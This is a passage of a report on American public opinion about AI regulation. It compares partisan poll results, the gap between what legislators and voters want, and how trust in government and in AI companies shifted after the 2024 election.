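In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a hypothetical candidate, randomly varying the candidate's party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made the respondent more or less likely to vote for that person. Republicans nationally were close to neutral about candidates who would limit state AI laws. But in the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican candidates who took that position lost support even among Republican voters. Candidates of either party gained support by promising to make AI companies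 liable for harm to children.

### Has the government done enough?

The largest partisan gap on regulation comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The margin of error on the Republican figure is between 5 and 6 points, so that survey alone can't establish a Republican majority. When the center surveyed mostly the same people again in June and July, the shares were 80% and 58%, which put the Republican figure far enough above half to count as a majority.

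Vanderbilt University polled 1,032 adults during the same period, in late February, and got the opposite order. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI. Chance could explain the 5-point Republican lead, but not the difference between this result and Annenberg's, in which Democrats led by 24 points.

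The two questions probably measured different things. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people in early 2026 to judge what the government had done, and by then Trump had run it for a year. In its results, 39% of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount and only 7% said too much, compared with 9% of Democrats. So the gap comes mostly from Republicans who were satisfied with current policy, not from those who wanted less regulation. A Republican could want AI regulated, as in Vanderbilt's poll, and also think Trump was already doing it.

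Vanderbilt's question may also have covered more than AI. The Daily Record's *VU Unity Poll* describes the same figures as support for "technology regulation", and Axios mentions the regulation of technology companies. Republicans who resent those companies for other reasons, such as their past moderation of conservative posts, could have said yes without thinking much about AI.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have regulated AI better than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. The center stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues it tested and contrasts it with gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But the gap on prescription drug prices was almost the same, at 66 points. AI looks a little less partisan than the most contested issues,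 though the gap was still far larger when the question named the two candidates than when it asked about policy.

### Politicians divide more than voters

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The parties agreed that regulation was urgent, with 65% of legislators saying it was better to start now than to wait. They disagreed about what kind of regulation they wanted. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, while 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and just over 40 of the respondents were Democrats. Even so, the 29-point gap between the parties on formal regulation is well above the roughly 17 points that chance could explain.

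Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern in state legislation. In 2019 Illinois legislators of both parties supported a bill requiring companies to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring companies to report applicants' race if they relied on AI to choose whom to interview in person. Idaho's legislature unanimously passed a bill on AI tools that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, but only after its sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus" in which Republicans accept light rules to prevent stricter ones and Democrats accept them as a first step.

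That warning applies to Gallup's question, which was not about any particular rule. It applies less well to the Maryland surveys, in which most Republicans supported a compulsory government test for bias. On autonomous weapons, 65% of Democratic legislators and 29% of Republican legislators thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Among voters in the 2025 Maryland survey, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans wanted a treaty banning the weapons. The questions and dates differ, but the gap between the parties was much larger among legislators than among voters.

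Local officials were less divided, and the gap between the parties narrowed for a time. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, Democratic officials supported AI regulation more strongly and consistently than Republican officials, but Republican support rose towards a majority between the two years.

By 2026 Congress had divided much more clearly. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur classified 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, less than 15% held the opposite view. The categories were subjective, and Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected. The categories also combined views of AI with views of regulation, since Mathur usually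 counted support for deregulation as a positive view of AI. No Republican she interviewed wanted no regulation at all, and members of both parties can still vote together, as they did when the Senate voted 99–1 against the state-law ban.

### Why leaders can differ from their voters

Politicians can ignore what their voters want with little political risk if those voters care more about other things. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. One voter in four expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. About one in fourteen of those who expected extinction named AI, which made them hardly more likely to do so than other voters.

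A Republican senator who opposes AI rules therefore risks few votes, even if most Republicans in the state support the rules. The companies affected care much more than voters do. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry was putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the 2026 elections. Voters in Toscano and Stone's experiment said that a candidate's position on AI would affect their choice, which suggests that opposing the rules could lose more votes. But the experiment gave them almost nothing else to judge the candidate by, whereas real voters also weigh issues such as prices and immigration.

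AI was becoming a higher priority for Americans in 2026. It ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a poll covered in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, but it had risen more than any other issue. Jain compares the situation to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in that year's elections until the court did it.

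## Trust in government and technology companies before and after the 2024 election

While Biden was president, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that the federal government could regulate AI well. By March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Democrats had become the more doubtful party. A smaller partisan gap has also opened in trust in the companies that build AI, probably for partly different reasons.

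### Wanting rules without trusting the government to write them

In an April 2023 Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters, 76% said it was at least somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but 59% had little or no confidence that it could do so properly. At least 35% of voters must therefore have held both views.

The parties differed more on confidence in the government than on the need for federal regulation. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call federal regulation important (82% to 71%) and to have at least some confidence in the government (50% to 31%).

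*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that neither trust in government nor political ideology had a clear effect on support for regulating AI, and that trust in technology companies had no significant effect. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people in the United States who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less supportive of regulation. The first study measured only whether people thought AI "requires regulation", while the second covered stronger measures such as slowdowns and bans, which may explain the difference.

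### Big government and big tech in 2023

In September 2023, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to distrust large technology companies. In a survey of 1,006 adults, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) found that 76% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans thought these companies should have less power over AI. It also found that 71% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans supported breaking up the big AI companies.

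The wording encouraged these answers and probably raised the totals in both parties. Before the question about power, respondents read that four companies "dominate" AI, and the only alternative offered was that such dominance was "okay". Only half the sample answered that question, so the parties could really differ by several points despite the exact tie.

The parties disagreed much more about giving the government a larger role. In the same survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported having a federal agency regulate AI. Monmouth University had found a wider gap earlier that year, with 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans in favor.

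Vanderbilt also asked about a team of government AI experts, which 86% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported. It then gave respondents an argument that government was already "too big and bloated" and a reply that private contractors would charge high fees and serve their own interests. Democratic support for government experts barely changed (82%), but Republican support fell to 44%. Many Republicans evidently disliked the power of technology companies but preferred contractors to a larger government.

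### The reversal after the election

In 2024 and February 2026, Pew asked adults the same two questions about their confidence in the government and in companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the share who had "not too much" or no confidence in each. The table gives the figures for Republicans, then Democrats, with the partisan gap in brackets.

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | February 2026 |
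|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 / 54 (−16) | 61 / 74 (+13) |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 / 59 (−1) | 53 / 65 (+12) |

The partisan gap in trust swung by 29 points for government and 13 for companies. Both changes exceed the roughly 5 points that chance could plausibly produce between surveys of this size. On government, Democrats moved by 20 points and Republicans by 9. On companies, the two parties moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, so the national figure was 59% in both years.

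Six in ten Republicans still had little or no confidence in the government after a year of Trump's presidency. Most Democrats still wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll from February and March 2026, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government for that role, 15% of each party chose the states, and most of the rest were unsure.

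A Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025 helps show when the reversal happened. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union, at 54% compared with a third of Republicans. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

The March 2025 figures aren't directly comparable with the other two, because Pew asked about trust in "the U.S." rather than confidence in its government. Respondents also rated the country alongside the EU and China, which may have made some of them think about national loyalty. Only 38% of Republicans expressed distrust in that survey, compared with the 61% who lacked confidence in February 2026, but this difference doesn't show that Republicans lost confidence in the government in between. The gap between the parties is a better guide,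 because a change in wording that affects both parties similarly doesn't change it. Distrust was 18 points higher among Democrats in March 2025, so most or all of the reversal had probably happened by then.

The EU result may have little to do with Trump. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. Those preferences could be much older than Trump's second term, and Pew has no comparable pre-election figure for the EU.

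Other pollsters have found signs of the same reversal. When Fox News repeated its question about confidence in January 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the government, close to the 59% in 2023. But 55% of Republican men and 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident, compared with 28% of Trump voters in 2023. In May 2026, CBS News found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

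### Is it about who holds power?

The simplest explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. Pew's figures on government fit this closely. In both surveys, a lack of confidence was more common in the party out of power, by 16 points under Biden and 13 under Trump. Averaged over the two surveys, 65.5% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats lacked confidence, so there was little lasting difference between the parties. Jones suggested a similar explanation for the rise in Republican support for AI development from December 2024.

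An experiment on a topic other than AI also provides evidence of this effect. In *Politics of Food* (Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski, 2025), 5,566 Democrats read about spraying citrus crops with antibiotics. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had defended the practice under both Trump and Biden, using the same scientific evidence, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the defense to either administration. They chose at random which one each participant read about. Among Democrats who read about Biden's EPA, 28.6% wanted spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1% of those who read about Trump's. The Trump group also had less trust in the agency's scientific evaluation.

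The evidence was identical, so the president's name must have caused the difference. However, the experiment included no Republicans, and the 7.5-point effect is much smaller than the 20-point rise in doubt that Pew found among Democrats. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since one measures support for spraying and the other measures confidence in AI regulation, but other causes may well have contributed to the rise.

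Democrats may have been reacting to what Trump did. He had revoked Biden's AI order by March 2025, and by February 2026 he was trying to stop states from enforcing their own rules. Democrats who wanted strong regulation had reason to lose confidence in the government regardless of party. This explanation fits Republicans less well. Most Republicans in the University of Maryland's surveys supported mandatory government tests of AI systems, yet Republican confidence rose under an administration that favored fewer rules. Some may not have known about the change in policy, or may have trusted Trump to act if AI became dangerous.

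Party control of the government doesn't readily explain the change in trust in technology companies, whose executives are not elected. If it did, Democrats should have trusted companies more than Republicans did under Biden, but the parties were level in 2024. Party control could still have an indirect effect if Republicans trust companies more because they trust Trump's government to oversee them.

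### Is it about AI itself?

Voters may instead have followed their leaders' views of AI. Trump and Vance promoted it as an economic opportunity, which could have made Republicans more favorable to the technology and the companies that make it, and Democrats less favorable. This would explain the 13-point swing on companies better than party control does. The partisan gap in Pew's polls on general worry about AI also moved 14 points in the same direction between 2023 and 2025, so a change in attitudes to AI as a whole could explain both shifts.

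Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, nine months into Trump's term, and found few signs of a party division over AI's risks and benefits (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Among Democrats, 48.7% considered AI very or extremely risky for society and 27.1% expected it to be very or extremely beneficial. Among Republicans, the figures were 47.0% and 29.0%. These results are evidence against a strong effect of party cues, but they don't rule out a moderate one. If Republicans had previously seen more risk than Democrats, as Pew's series on worry about AI suggests, cues could have closed that gap.

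Republicans have also resisted some of the cues. Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment found that Republicans in strongly pro-Trump states penalized candidates of their own party who wanted to limit state AI laws. In the Maryland surveys, Republican support for government testing of AI rose after Trump revoked an order that had called for it. Party control of the government explains that rise better than the cues do.

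### Is it about the executives?

A third possibility is that voters came to associate technology companies with Trump. The day after his inauguration, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to build AI data centers. If such appearances affected trust, the partisan gap in trust should vary with how close each company seemed to the administration, whereas a general change in attitudes to AI would affect AI companies more evenly.

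The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of the reputations of well-known companies, gives a rough measure of how trust in technology companies changed in each party. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. For Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the gap was only 1 point in 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the government use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, according to The Washington Times (2026).

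The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic fits the idea that ties to Trump matter, but doesn't prove it. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that apart from Anthropic the AI firms had "all shifted to the right". But Anthropic first entered the poll in 2026, so there is no 2024 score to show whether it shifted too. Its gap might already have been 1 point before the dispute, or the dispute might have cancelled a Republican lead like OpenAI's.

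In Pew's February 2026 survey, 44% of adults used OpenAI's ChatGPT and 6% used Anthropic's Claude, so people with an opinion of Anthropic may follow AI more closely than most. Partisan gaps in views of social media companies may reflect arguments about free speech more than AI. Meta, for example, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, which pleased many conservatives.

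Party control probably explains most of the swing in trust in government. Companies' association with Trump is a poor explanation for that swing, even if it explains the company scores. Disliking Altman's visit to the White House might make a Democrat doubt that Trump would regulate OpenAI strictly, but it would hardly account for a swing on government more than twice as large as the one on companies. Cues about AI and executives' ties to Trump are more plausible explanations for the change in trust in companies, though the polls can't show how much each contributed.

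### The missing experiment

A direct test would show voters the same AI rule and randomly vary which party's leaders they were told supported it. The closest study on AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), instead varied whether respondents learned about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates. It then measured attitudes including support for halting AI development.

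In a December 2025 poll, the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose it. Demand Progress did not ask a comparison group the same question without Trump's name, so the effect of naming him is unknown.

In January 2026, Toscano and Stone tested whether voters agreed with statements by several public figures. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV, who called on AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment", and least with Marc Andreessen, a technology investor. The statements differed, so voters may have been responding to the words, the speaker or both. A survey could separate these effects by showing the same statement to several groups of voters and naming a different speaker to each.

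### Whom Americans trust instead

Distrust remained widespread in late 2026. In an October survey of 2,980 Americans, 71% did not trust big technology companies "at all" to act in society's interest when developing data centers (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Most Republicans shared that view, although they were slightly less negative than other Americans. A smaller share of respondents, 59%, did not trust the national government at all. In another October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

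In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to pick the three groups they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, at 48%, while 33% picked a new federal agency and 21% picked AI companies.

Formal independence might not protect a regulator from partisan distrust. Burnitt and colleagues analyzed television news from 2009 to 2024 and found that 40% of reports on regulations by executive agencies also named a presidential administration within 15 seconds, compared with 34% for independent agencies.
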